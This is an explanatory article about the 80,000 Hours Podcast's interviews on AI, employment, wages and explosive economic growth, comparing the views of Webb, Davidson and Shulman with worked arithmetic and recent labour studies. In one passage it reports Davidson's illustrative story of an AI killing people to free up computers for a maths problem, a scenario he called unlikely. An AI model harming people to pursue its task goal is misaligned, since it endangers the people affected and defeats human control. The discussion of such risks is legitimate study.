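# The 80,000 Hours Podcast on AI, jobs and economic growth

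## The podcast and its episodes on the AI economy

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is a long-form interview show about the world's largest problems and the careers that might help with them. Its publisher, 80,000 Hours, is a nonprofit named after the number of hours in an average working life. It gives career advice to people who want their work to do good. Since 2023 the show has become mostly about artificial intelligence, and its guests have given long and conflicting accounts of how AI will affect jobs, wages and economic growth.

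### History and format

The first episode came out in June 2017, according to the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism. That movement tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Robert Wiblin has always been the main host. He studied genetics and economics and worked as a research economist for Australian government agencies before he joined the charity in 2015. Luisa Rodriguez, who had researched the cost-effectiveness of charities and which global problems deserve priority, became the second host. Zershaaneh Qureshi and Tom Reed have joined since, and 80,000 Hours listed all four as hosts by November 2026.

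80,000 Hours had released 338 episodes by early June 2026, totalling about 760 hours of audio, with a median length of 2 hours 20 minutes. The charity's website carries full transcripts with time-stamped chapters, and often a list of the works mentioned. Guests sometimes correct themselves in the transcripts. Tom Davidson, a researcher who forecasts the effects of AI, talked Rodriguez through a story in which an AI kills people to free up computers for a maths problem. He added a note to the transcript saying that he had meant to illustrate an idea and did not think those events were likely.

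Rodriguez has said that she and Wiblin spend about a week preparing for each AI interview, and it shows in how long they pursue an objection. Guests are still less precise in conversation than in print. For example, the economist Michael Webb said that economists usually date the arrival of information technology to 1971, but he was guessing when he explained why. Figures that guests quote from memory need checking against the underlying research.

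### The turn to AI

For years the show covered pandemics, nuclear war, factory farming and global health, with AI as one subject among many. Wiblin said in an August 2023 conversation, which he and Rodriguez released in *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (2025), that he had found AI frightening and had done fewer interviews on it as a result. He said that ChatGPT and the progress around it "just forced our hand".

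The change was already under way by May 2023. Introducing the Davidson interview that month, Wiblin told listeners that the show had managed only two AI episodes in six months, because finding guests and editing took so long, and he promised more. In August, Rodriguez said Wiblin had done about eight AI interviews. By then Wiblin had also given his own view of the economics. He accepted that factory automation had ruined many individuals without causing lasting unemployment, but he doubted that there would be paid jobs for children born in 2023, or at least for their children. Knowing that he held this strong opinion helps when reading the transcripts.

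In a staff update from late 2025, 80,000 Hours explained the new focus. The podcast team, like the rest of the charity, thought its best chance of improving the long-run future lay in the transition to "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. More and more people in power had to make decisions about the technology without any background in it, and the team had been studying it for a decade. The team expected about 80% of episodes to be about AI for the foreseeable future. The share is much lower across the whole back catalogue, where the 80,000 Hours index listed 90 of 277 episodes under AI in July 2026.

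The team also had evidence of the podcast's influence from a 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, which asked people what drew them to work on global catastrophic risks. Of those who said 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them, 45% cited the podcast as an important part of that. The survey covered people who already cared about such risks, so it is weak evidence of the show's influence on the officials and executives the team now hopes to reach. Some regular listeners replied to the update that the show had become narrow and repetitive, and a team member shared that worry.

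By summer 2026 Rodriguez and Cox were describing the podcast's aim as helping the world "safely navigate the transition to transformative AI". By then the podcast had also begun publishing short videos between its long interviews, each on a single piece of news and often ten or twenty minutes long. In November 2026 the team gathered ten older episodes into a separate feed as a crash course on AI.

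### Ten episodes on work, growth and power

Rodriguez conducted the first two economic interviews less than four months apart, and her guests disagreed about whether AI could make the economy grow many times faster. *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world* (Rodriguez, Harris and Wiblin, 2023) introduced the idea. In *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss, lower incomes* (Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues, 2023), Webb, an economist, doubted it. A year later, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) gave the most detailed description of an economy run by machines. That episode is more than four hours long and is the first of two parts.

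From late 2025, the podcast's focus gradually shifted from growth towards power and what happens to people the economy no longer needs. Two examples are *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (Rodriguez, 2025) and *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (80,000 Hours, 2026).

| Date | Guest | Post at the time | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Tom Davidson | Senior research analyst, Open Philanthropy | How long will AI take to go from doing a fifth of human work to doing all of it, and what happens to growth? |
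| August 2023 | Michael Webb | Economist (DeepMind, the British government, Stanford) | Will AI cause job loss, lower incomes and more inequality, or the opposite? |
| June 2024 | Carl Shulman | Independent researcher | What would the economy look like if AI could do everything people can, just as cheaply in energy? |
| February 2025 | Compilation: 14 past guests, with Wiblin and Rodriguez | Various | Where do the guests disagree about AI, including on jobs and growth? |
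| October 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Founder of the AI Futures Project, formerly at OpenAI | How might a race to build superhuman AI unfold, and who would control the result? |
| January 2026 | David Duvenaud | Professor of computer science, University of Toronto | Could people lose control of their future even if AI does what its operators want? |
| February 2026 | Ajeya Cotra | Researcher on AI risk | Can AI companies rely on AI to make AI safe? |
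| March 2026 | Rose Hadshar | Researcher, Forethought | What leverage do citizens keep once AI can replace their labour? |
| April 2026 | None (Wiblin alone) | Host | Did a famous study really show that 95% of company AI pilots fail? |
| May 2026 | Benjamin Todd | Cofounder of 80,000 Hours | How should people plan a career when AI may soon do most jobs? |

Of these interviewees, the hosts introduced only Webb as an economist. Davidson had studied physics and philosophy, and Shulman had studied philosophy and law. Davidson's employer, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, is also the charity's largest funder.

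### Output, productivity and growth

An economy's output is the value of all the goods and services it produces in a year. Its growth rate is the percentage by which output rises from one year to the next, after adjusting for rising prices. Productivity is output per hour of work. Output can grow because people work more hours or because each hour yields more, so if hours rise by 1% and productivity by 2%, output grows by about 3%. World output has grown at roughly that rate in recent decades.

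A higher level of output is easy to confuse with a higher growth rate. Suppose AI lets every worker in a country produce 10% more, and the change takes ten years to spread. Growth is about one percentage point faster for that decade and then returns to its old rate, though the country stays richer. For growth to stay high, productivity has to keep rising year after year, and over the long run those gains come mostly from new ideas and techniques.

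Growth figures also leave out who gets the money. Wages can fall in a fast-growing economy if the owners of the machines collect the gains.

### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A job consists of many tasks, and a machine may take over only some of them. Todd gave Qureshi the example of radiologists, who he said spend only about a third of their time interpreting medical scans. They spend much of the rest explaining results to patients, working with other hospital staff and deciding whether to trust a scan. He estimated that AI raises their productivity by only 20% or 30%, although people have predicted for years that it would put them out of work because it reads images well.

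The arithmetic supports his claim. In a nine-hour day, a radiologist would spend three hours on images and six on everything else. If AI doubles the speed of the image work, the same day's work takes seven and a half hours, a productivity gain of 20%. If AI triples the speed, the gain is 29%. Even if AI read every scan instantly, the rest of the work would still take six hours, so the gain could not exceed 50%. The work besides reading images is a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become.

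Economists use "exposure" to mean the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or change. Measured by time, the radiologist in this example is one-third exposed to image-reading AI. Exposure does not measure whether an employer will pay for the technology, whether the law allows it, or whether the worker ends up with less or more to do. Webb told Rodriguez and colleagues that well-paid professions are among the most exposed to AI, which does not imply that lawyers and accountants will lose their jobs.

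Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well. Any desk job would then be almost completely exposed. The definition doesn't cover physical work. When Davidson described AI taking over the work of AI companies' own staff, he meant work people can do on a laptop, not stacking chips in the data centre. Shulman's scenario includes capable robots from early on. Two guests can therefore agree on when AGI will arrive and still expect very different economies a year later, depending on how soon they think machines will be able to fix a boiler or build a factory.

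### How long an economy takes to double

Growth compounds, so small differences in the annual rate become large over time. An economy growing at a rate *g* is (1 + *g*)ⁿ times its original size after *n* years. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *n* gives the doubling time:

*n* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years (0.693 / 0.0198), while one growing at 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years (0.693 / 0.262).

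| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 1,024 |

In these interviews, explosive growth means world output growing by about 30% a year or more. Rodriguez described it to Davidson as growth about ten times faster than over the last century. Davidson asked her to imagine everything that had changed since 1970, from crude computers to the smartphone, arriving in five years instead of fifty. The comparison is roughly right, since fifty years of 3% growth multiplies output by 4.4 and five years of 30% growth multiplies it by 3.7.

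In the 80,000 Hours interview with Shulman, Wiblin said Shulman thought the world economy could eventually double in well under a year, compared with every 15 years today. Fifteen years is a little short, since it implies annual growth of 4.7%, and at 3% a doubling takes about 23 years. But this difference barely affects the comparison with an economy that doubles within a year.

### What divides the guests

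Much of the disagreement is over two questions, one of which is how fast AI will spread through the economy. A new tool raises output only where people use it, and that depends on costs, laws, habits and people's willingness to reorganise their workplaces. Webb starts by asking how long electricity and computing took to spread. Both are general-purpose technologies, meaning that they came to be used across most of the economy.

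The other question is whether AI can speed up innovation. AI that only does existing work more cheaply resembles the 10% gain described above, a large benefit that eventually levels off. If AI can also do research, it could keep raising productivity, and some of that research could go into building better AI. Davidson and Shulman put the automation of AI research near the centre of their forecasts.

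For a few years, one part of the economy could behave as Webb expected and another as Davidson expected. For example, an AI company could automate most of its own research while a nearby hospital still books appointments by phone.

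## Michael Webb's case for gradual change in jobs and wages

Webb expects gradual change because he thinks employers, professions and customers have to do slow work of their own before a model changes how people work. He doesn't think AI itself is weak. In 2017, while working at the AI company DeepMind, he asked its researchers when an algorithm would be able to write an undergraduate essay on the philosopher Michel Foucault. They all thought it was decades away. A few years later he gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, an essay title from his own student days and got a decent answer. When he spoke to Rodriguez and colleagues in 2023, he thought existing models could power 20 or 30 years of growth even if nobody trained a larger one.

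### Which jobs AI could change

Inventors are better placed than economists to judge which tasks a machine will take over, and they write down what they know when they apply for patents. Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, therefore compared the text of patents with official descriptions of what workers do.

The job descriptions come from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides each occupation into tasks. A doctor's tasks, for example, might include interpreting tests to diagnose a patient. The more a task's wording overlaps with that of AI patents, the higher its score for exposure to AI, and an occupation's score is based on the scores of its tasks. Webb estimated that a patent costs $10,000 to $20,000, so inventors mostly file for things they expect to work. They also file years before most employers adopt the invention.

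Patents go back far enough for Webb to try the method on industrial robots and software, whose effects he could already observe. Parking attendants scored high for software, while barbers and podiatrists scored low. Employment and wages had fallen in high-scoring occupations, and Webb used the size of those declines to predict AI's effects on jobs and pay.

Robots mostly affected low-paid jobs and software affected mid-paid jobs, as other economists had found by other methods. For AI, exposure rose with pay up to about the 88th percentile (jobs that pay more than 88% of others), then fell among the highest earners, such as chief executives. Clinical lab technicians, chemical engineers and optometrists were among the most exposed. College professors were among the least exposed because the patents dated from before 2020, when few inventors were patenting systems that could write fluent prose.

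In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, measured exposure to language models directly. The second "GPTs" in the title stands for general-purpose technologies. Human reviewers and GPT-4 judged whether a language model, or software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for each task. The researchers estimated that about 80% of US workers could see at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could see at least half affected.

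The 19% figure depends heavily on how much new software one assumes. Using only the human reviewers' ratings, Eloundou and colleagues found that only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the language models of the time. The share rose as high as 49% when they included other kinds of generative AI and supporting software.

Webb told Rodriguez that the OpenAI researchers had found almost exactly the same relationship between pay and exposure to AI as he had. But the jobs they found most exposed were very different, and included translators, journalists and mathematicians. The agreement is good evidence that AI affects well-paid work more than earlier automation did, but we can learn little from it about any particular occupation.

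You can't get a number of lost jobs from either measure. Webb's scores only rank occupations. The think tank Brookings, which used his method in *What jobs are affected by AI*, warned that the scores were not percentages of tasks. Eloundou and colleagues did not separate tasks where AI helps a worker from tasks where it replaces one, and they gave no timeline. Schmidt and Seegmiller point out that AI's effect on the demand for workers has also been difficult to measure, even though firms have been investing in AI for well over a decade.

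### Why automation may not reduce employment

Webb's test on robots and software found that employment fell in the exposed occupations, but he said people find work elsewhere. He asked Rodriguez to imagine that automation cut a £400 monthly grocery bill to £50. Many farm and food workers would lose their jobs, but every household would have £350 more to spend each month, and some of that would go to restaurants or therapists. If everyone tried to rent a better flat instead, rents would rise and landlords would get the money, but they would spend it too. Farms provided 90% of American jobs in 1790 and provide 1.7% today, and the shift did not cause lasting mass unemployment.

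Employment can even rise in the industry that automates. Webb's example, which he credited to the economist James Bessen, is the cash machine. It took over handing out money, so each bank branch needed fewer staff. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them, and the total number of branch staff rose.

Suppose a bank has 100 branches with 20 staff each, or 2,000 people in total. Cash machines let it run each branch with 14 staff. If it opens 50 more branches, it employs 2,100 people, but if it opens only 40 more, it employs 1,960. The result depends on demand elasticity, which is how much more of something people buy when its price falls. It also depends on whether staff complement the machines, meaning their work becomes more valuable as the machines' part gets cheaper.

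The number of US bank tellers fell from more than half a million in 2010 to fewer than 400,000 by 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as customers moved to online banking and banks closed branches. In 2023, Webb still described the rise in branch staff as current. The last row of the table extends the invented example to a time when most customers bank by phone.

| Stage | Branches | Staff per branch | Total staff |
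|---|---|---|---|
| Before cash machines | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| With cash machines | 150 | 14 | 2,100 |
| With phone banking | 100 | 12 | 1,200 |

Cash machines took over one task inside the branch, while phone banking meant many customers no longer had a reason to visit. Webb's mechanism works as long as customers still need the part of the service that staff provide. A technology that keeps improving can help staff at first and replace them later.

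Webb thought demand would not always rise enough to prevent layoffs. He thought most companies would keep all their salespeople and sell more if AI made them five times as productive, but he expected at least some care homes to dismiss half their nurses if it made them twice as productive.

### Wages and inequality

Webb thought AI's effect on pay gaps would vary from task to task, although high exposure in well-paid jobs might suggest that the gaps would narrow. He described *Generative AI at Work* (2023), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents whose chat software suggested replies. The suggestions helped the weakest agents a great deal and the best hardly at all. Webb thought this was because an agent can't do better than solve the customer's problem, which the best already did. Software design has no such limit. A senior engineer who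 once needed ten programmers to carry out a design might manage alone, and would gain far more than a beginner.

Webb drew on historian Robert Allen's work on Britain's Industrial Revolution to describe the economy as a whole. Workers' share of national income fell at first while the owners of capital gained, and later the workers caught up. Webb argues that companies need a lot of money to install new machines, so people with money to invest do well early on. Once the machines are in place, entrepreneurs find new ways to make workers productive, and wages rise. He put this process at 50 to 100 years in Britain, which is longer than most careers. He would not be surprised to see the same pattern with AI, perhaps faster.

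### How quickly employers adopt AI

Webb says electricity and computing each took about 30 years to reach 50% adoption, counting from 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computing. Computers and software made up only about 2% of US capital equipment in 1990, and 8% in 2000.

His most striking case is the telephone exchange. Inventors had an automatic version by 1892, but the number of human operators peaked around 1920, when the telephone company AT&T was the largest employer in the United States. The last manual operators worked until about 1980. Operators did more than connect calls, so AT&T had to reorganise the work around them. It also had to pay a large fixed cost at every exchange. If converting an exchange costs as much as ten years of one operator's wages, an exchange with 50 operators recovers the cost in about ten weeks, while a village exchange with one operator takes ten years.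 AT&T therefore started with the big cities.

Webb acknowledged that language models differ from earlier technologies. One model can do many kinds of work from the first day. Its developer has already paid for the training, so a self-employed person can start using it for the price of a subscription. It can also translate the old code that makes bank computer systems expensive to replace.

Webb still expected delay. Doctors and lawyers help set the rules for their own professions, and he was sure such groups would hold back change for a long time. Companies also have good reason to wait. They are liable for their software's mistakes, and if they expect a much better model next year, adopting one now would mean paying for the changeover twice.

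Individuals have adopted AI faster than they adopted computers. More than a billion people use AI four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, whereas few households had a computer four years after 1971. Adoption by companies is harder to assess, partly because of a bad statistic. In August 2025 news outlets reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, citing a study carrying MIT's name. 80,000 Hours' *'95% of AI Pilots Fail'* (2026) rebuts the claim.

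As Wiblin explained, 60% of the organisations in the study had looked into custom AI tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into use with a marked effect on productivity or profit within six months. So 80% had never run a pilot, and about a quarter of those that had were successful. Staff at more than 90% of the companies regularly used generative AI in their work.

Wiblin was right about the arithmetic, but his 25% is no more reliable than the 95% it replaces. The figures seem to come from 52 interviews, which would mean about ten companies with pilots and two or three successes. Wiblin himself said the study was too weak to teach us anything new about AI. It does give Webb some weak support, since the main reason pilots went no further was that organisations were unwilling to adopt new tools. Employees can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but a company that wants to rebuild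 its work around one faces many of the problems AT&T had.

Webb also asked Rodriguez whether it would be legal in ten years for a language model to prescribe medicine, a question that now has a partial answer. He thought the technology was already good enough. Rodriguez thought interest groups might well keep it illegal, though she wouldn't have been surprised either way.

Three years after Webb's interview, at least one state had let an AI issue first prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a programme that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly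 sample. Utah already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications. The state acted faster than Webb's account of medical lobbies would suggest, but the pilot covers only acne in one state, so doctors still do nearly all prescribing.

### Who loses when employers stop hiring

Webb thinks jobs mostly disappear through natural wastage, where employers don't replace people who leave. In his example, half of McDonald's workers leave within six months, so a fully automated McDonald's could stop hiring and have no staff within a year. (If half left every six months, a quarter would remain after a year.) Young people see that an occupation is shrinking and choose another, while older workers stay. He recalled that the number of 25-year-olds in British manufacturing fell by about 90% between 1990 and 2010, and the number of 55-year-olds rose.

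Webb made an exception for older workers in towns with one large employer. When that employer's plant closes, people often take a lasting pay cut of around 25%, and they can't easily sell their houses and leave. He hoped AI would do less of this damage, because he suspected most desk jobs are in cities.

Natural wastage also takes time. If 10% of a firm's staff leave each year and it hires nobody, 81% are still there after two years. A firm that needs only half its workers by then would have to dismiss 31 of every original 100, but over seven years enough people would leave that it wouldn't have to dismiss anyone.

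Some of the evidence from 2026 fits Webb's account well. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, reported in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

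It is harder to tell whether young people have found other work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. A gap like this can appear even if nobody is out of work. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten move from the first group to the second. Employment in the exposed jobs is then 90 against 110, a gap of 18%. If the ten had become unemployed instead, the gap would be 10%. So we can't tell from the 19% figure how many young people moved to other jobs, as Webb expects, and how many are looking for work.

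These studies also don't establish that AI is the cause. The Burning Glass researchers say it may be, but high interest rates or a post-pandemic correction could also leave employment below its old trend. White-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT came out. If AI started that fall, employers reacted much faster than the history Webb describes would suggest. Comparing exposed jobs with others, as the French study did, rules out causes that affect all young workers equally, but not a slump that happens to hit exposed industries harder.

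Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Head Topics (November 2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), a July interview with the economist Jed Kolko, started from the premise that AI had shown up in share prices, investment and electricity demand but not very much in labour markets.

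A more serious problem for Webb is that older workers may well keep their jobs while the young go elsewhere, as he says, and still end up earning less. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) also compared patents with job tasks, but separated technologies that save labour from those that make workers more useful. Using US administrative records, they found that labour-saving technology reduced the earnings of exposed workers of all ages, in both blue-collar and white-collar jobs.

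### Human carers and robot nannies

Rodriguez asked Webb whether any of this would still apply once AI could do most tasks. He said it would, and mostly described old trends continuing. By his figures, the average American working week has fallen from 70 hours in 1870 to 35, and people now spend more of their lives in education and retirement. He expected them to keep using part of their extra wealth to work less.

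Webb thought that even if AI did 90% of cognitive tasks, the remaining work would include a lot of care, because people would want humans to bring up children and look after the old. Populations are ageing, so demand for carers is rising while the share of people available to do the work is shrinking.

Webb looked to politics to keep these jobs decently paid. A minimum wage can give workers a larger share of what they produce, and he considered it very important for the lowest earners. His reasoning also implies a limit, because an employer loses money on anyone who costs more than they produce. If cheap machines reduce what customers will pay for human work, a high minimum wage could lead to job losses.

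Shulman doubts that the demand for human carers would last. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he argued that a mature robot would be better than a human nanny at almost everything parents want. It would be available day and night, know the child well, draw on experience with millions of other children and never slack off when the parents were out. Wiblin and Rodriguez put this argument directly after Webb's doubts about explosive growth in their 2025 compilation.

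He also argued that if people have similar incomes, an hour of someone else's care costs roughly what you earn in an hour. He thought most parents would not spend all day minding another family's child so that a human could mind theirs, when a better robot cost almost nothing.

Webb and Shulman were imagining different machines. Webb was talking about AI that does cognitive work and leaves physical work to people, so carers keep their jobs until robots are good enough to trust with a toddler. After that, their jobs depend on how much people will pay for a human simply because they are human, and nobody can test that yet. Shulman's argument about cost also assumes fairly equal incomes. If a few people owned most of the machines, they could easily afford human nannies, and others might need the money enough to take the job.

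## Whether AI will make economic growth explosive

Davidson thinks growth could become explosive because AI could take over inventing things, including better AI. Electricity and computers made workers more productive, but people still had to come up with the next invention, and the number of researchers grows slowly. Once machines can do research, the size of the research workforce depends on how many machines we build.

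### From AI research to all mental work

Davidson's first premise is that AI will automate AI research early. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he guessed that when AI can do 20% of the mental tasks in the economy, it might already do 40% or 50% of those in AI research. He weights tasks by what people earned for doing them in 2020. AI companies know their own work well and don't need to find customers for a tool they use themselves. Much of that work is writing code, and language models have plenty of examples to learn from. Doubling the output of an engineer who earns $500,000 is also worth far more than doubling that of a typical office worker.

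Davidson assumes that as AI takes over some research tasks, people move to the others. If AI does half the work, people can do twice as much of the other half, so research goes twice as fast. If AI does a share *a* of the work almost instantly, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). This is why the radiologist gained only 50% when *a* was one third. But Davidson expects *a* to keep rising in AI research, and at 90% the work would go ten times as fast.

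His second premise is that much better AI follows within a few years. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of mental tasks to doing all of them. He based this on "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. He guessed that AI able to do all mental tasks would need about 3,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20%. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, or sixfold for language models, and he thought AI's help with developing AI might raise that to thirtyfold. A 3,000-fold increase takes 4.5 years at sixfold growth, 3.5 at tenfold and 2.4 at thirtyfold.

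The 3,000 figure is very uncertain. Davidson thought anything from ten to a million was plausible, and part of his evidence was that human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees. He gave a 20% to 25% chance that the change would take less than a year, and about 20% that it would take more than ten. These estimates cover only the time until AI *could* do all mental work, not any further delay before employers use it.

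The third premise is that AI and robots then multiply the workforce that produces new ideas. Davidson put today's research workforce at tens of millions of people. He expected that the chips used to train AGI could immediately run about 100 million copies of it, and billions before long. He thought this would produce 100 times as many good ideas and make technological progress at least ten times faster. Experiments would still take time, but he thought AI could plan them much better and direct technicians through the night until robots took over. He accepted that drug trials in people would be particularly hard to speed up.

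### When research can outrun harder problems

Rodriguez asked Davidson whether AI scientists would run into the same problem as human ones, that ideas get harder to find. A standard equation from growth theory, which he didn't state in the interview, makes the question precise:

*g* = *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

Here *g* is the growth rate of technology, *A* is its current level, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

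Webb helped show that β is above zero. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), he and the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and John Van Reenen compared research effort with its results in several industries. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Assuming λ is 1, they estimated β at about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the US economy as a whole.

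Suppose AI does all the research and better technology increases the amount of research proportionally, so that *R* is proportional to *A*. Then *g* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β), and growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. In the table, λ is 1 and technology initially grows at 10% a year.

| β | Years for first doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
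| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 16.6 |

In the top row, the doubling times shorten so quickly that technology would become infinite after 20 years, which mathematicians call a singularity. A real economy would run into physical limits first.

With the 2020 estimates, chip research passes the test easily, but the economy as a whole fails it. An economy that fails the test would still get a large burst of progress. If research effort rose 100-fold and stayed there, with β at 3.1, technology would reach about 4.4 times its starting level before its growth fell back to the old rate. If that old rate were 1.5% a year, the rise would take about 21 years and average 7% a year, which is well short of explosive growth.

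Davidson told Rodriguez that AI and robots would more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if that difficulty rose very steeply. He expected the machine workforce to grow quickly too, perhaps doubling every year as robots built more robots. At that rate, technology would eventually improve by about 25% a year even with β at 3.1. Output would grow faster still, because the machines would double in number each year as well as improve.

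Robots may matter more than AI scientists to the argument for explosive growth. The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed the theory of an economy in which machines can do essentially all work. They concluded that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research would speed this up but might not be enough alone.

Davidson has since worked on the question with three economists, including Korinek. They circulated a draft in January 2026 and a revised version in April. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. In the first, several kinds of research help one another, as when better chips help software research. In the second, a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding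 ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years.

This makes the argument less dependent on β in any one field. Davidson and colleagues also found that bottlenecks did not change the result as long as AI took over tasks fast enough. But much of Webb's doubt is about whether AI will do so, and nobody has yet measured all the quantities in the model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves it to future work to estimate whether its own condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds once economic feedback is included. It also leaves open what research yields when an economy is not growing steadily, which is the situation Davidson is forecasting. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that software research also needs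 computing power for experiments and data for training, so a shortage of either could slow it.

### An economy that copies itself

Shulman starts from the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. At ordinary electricity prices, that much power costs a fraction of a cent an hour. He told 80,000 Hours that if a computer could do a skilled professional's work on the same power, companies would rush to build more.

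Computers don't need to be quite that efficient for his argument to work. Shulman thinks an H100, a widely used AI chip, does roughly as many calculations per second as a brain. It draws up to about 700 watts, which costs seven cents an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. He put the chip's price at about $30,000, which a professional on $100 an hour earns in 300 hours. The argument depends mostly on whether software can do the professional's job. If it can, the chip would pay for itself in less than two weeks of continuous work.

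Today a company that builds more factories eventually runs short of people to work in them. Shulman thinks robots would remove that limit, so the economy could keep copying all its parts until it ran short of energy, materials or ways to get rid of heat. He calculated that capturing 5% to 10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would provide about a million watts per person, which could power 50,000 brain-like computers or 10,000 human-sized robots. At $100 an hour each, those computers would earn about $44 billion a year per person (Shulman said more than $50 billion). Nobody would pay today's wages for labour that plentiful, so the figure is a rough indication of capacity but a poor guide to anyone's income.

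Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours how AI companies might build the robots. They would first automate their own research and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at everything, while most of the economy looked much as it does now. They would then buy or partner with car factories and convert them. At first they would hire millions of people, including unskilled workers whom the AI would coach through their phones. Rodriguez asked how much lobbying, regulation and slow learning would delay this. Kokotajlo said "enormously", which was why it took a whole year in his scenario.

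He and his colleagues based that timing on how fast countries have converted their economies in wartime, then guessed that superintelligence could do it about five times faster. The wartime comparison is useful, but production of one thing can rise much faster than the whole economy. American factories increased aircraft output enormously in the Second World War, yet the US economy grew by only about 19% in 1942, its fastest year, and it had idle workers and factories to draw on. Five years of growth at that rate, achieved in one year, would more than double output. The factor of five is based on little more than the observation that the best industrialists build much faster than their rivals.

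### Shulman's replies to the sceptics

Wiblin put it to Shulman that if computers are leading to explosive growth, growth should arguably be rising already, yet it has been flat or falling for 50 years. Shulman replied that computers have so far done only a small share of the economy's tasks, and that a billion times more arithmetic is not worth a billion times as much if everything else stays the same. He estimated that doubling the world's computing power has raised the computer industry's revenue by only about 15%.

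This is a reasonable explanation, but it means slow growth today is weak evidence either way. The 15% is a better test, because Shulman expects it to approach 100% as AI becomes able to replace people, and that rise should show up before world growth gets near 30%.

Wiblin also doubted that an economy could double in months. Shulman had pointed out that duckweed doubles in days, but Wiblin objected that larger and more complicated organisms take longer. Shulman answered that big animals spend most of their time finding food, and that farmed chickens with unlimited food grow huge in six weeks. He added that people spend years learning, whereas a trained AI can be copied. For machines, he considered how long they take to recover their cost or generate the energy used to make them. Good solar panels already generate that much energy in under a year, and he thought future technology could cut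 the doubling time for energy to about a month.

Duckweed shows that fast copying is physically possible, but it grows from sunlight, water and a few nutrients. A chip factory needs thousands of specialised parts and takes years to build, however profitable the chips are. Shulman accepted that a process with a fixed duration, such as growing a crystal, could slow everything down, though he hadn't found one that would. Growth would still be explosive if his estimate of a one-month doubling time were 30 times too fast, because 30% a year means doubling about every 32 months.

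Extra intelligence might also stop being useful. For example, a vastly larger computer might forecast the weather only a few days further ahead. But Shulman said most of his argument requires only very large numbers of AIs as good as the best people. Japan's economy is much larger than Singapore's because Japan has more people, even if they are no cleverer.

He thought economists' most important objection was the Baumol effect. When one part of the economy becomes very productive, its products get cheap, and people spend more of their income on whatever is still hard to produce. Farming shrank to a small part of the economy this way. If AI can't improve nursing or house building, those industries could eventually limit growth.

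Shulman replied that many economists who say this are assuming AI that can't do some human jobs, when the question is what happens if it can do them all. If there is still some work AI can't do, the formula from AI research gives a rough limit. If AI does 90% of the economy's work and people want everything in fixed proportions, output can rise tenfold before the last 10% stops further growth. Whether that counts as explosive depends on how long the rise takes. Over ten years it is growth of 26% a year, and over 30 years it is 8%.

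### New inventions still have to be adopted

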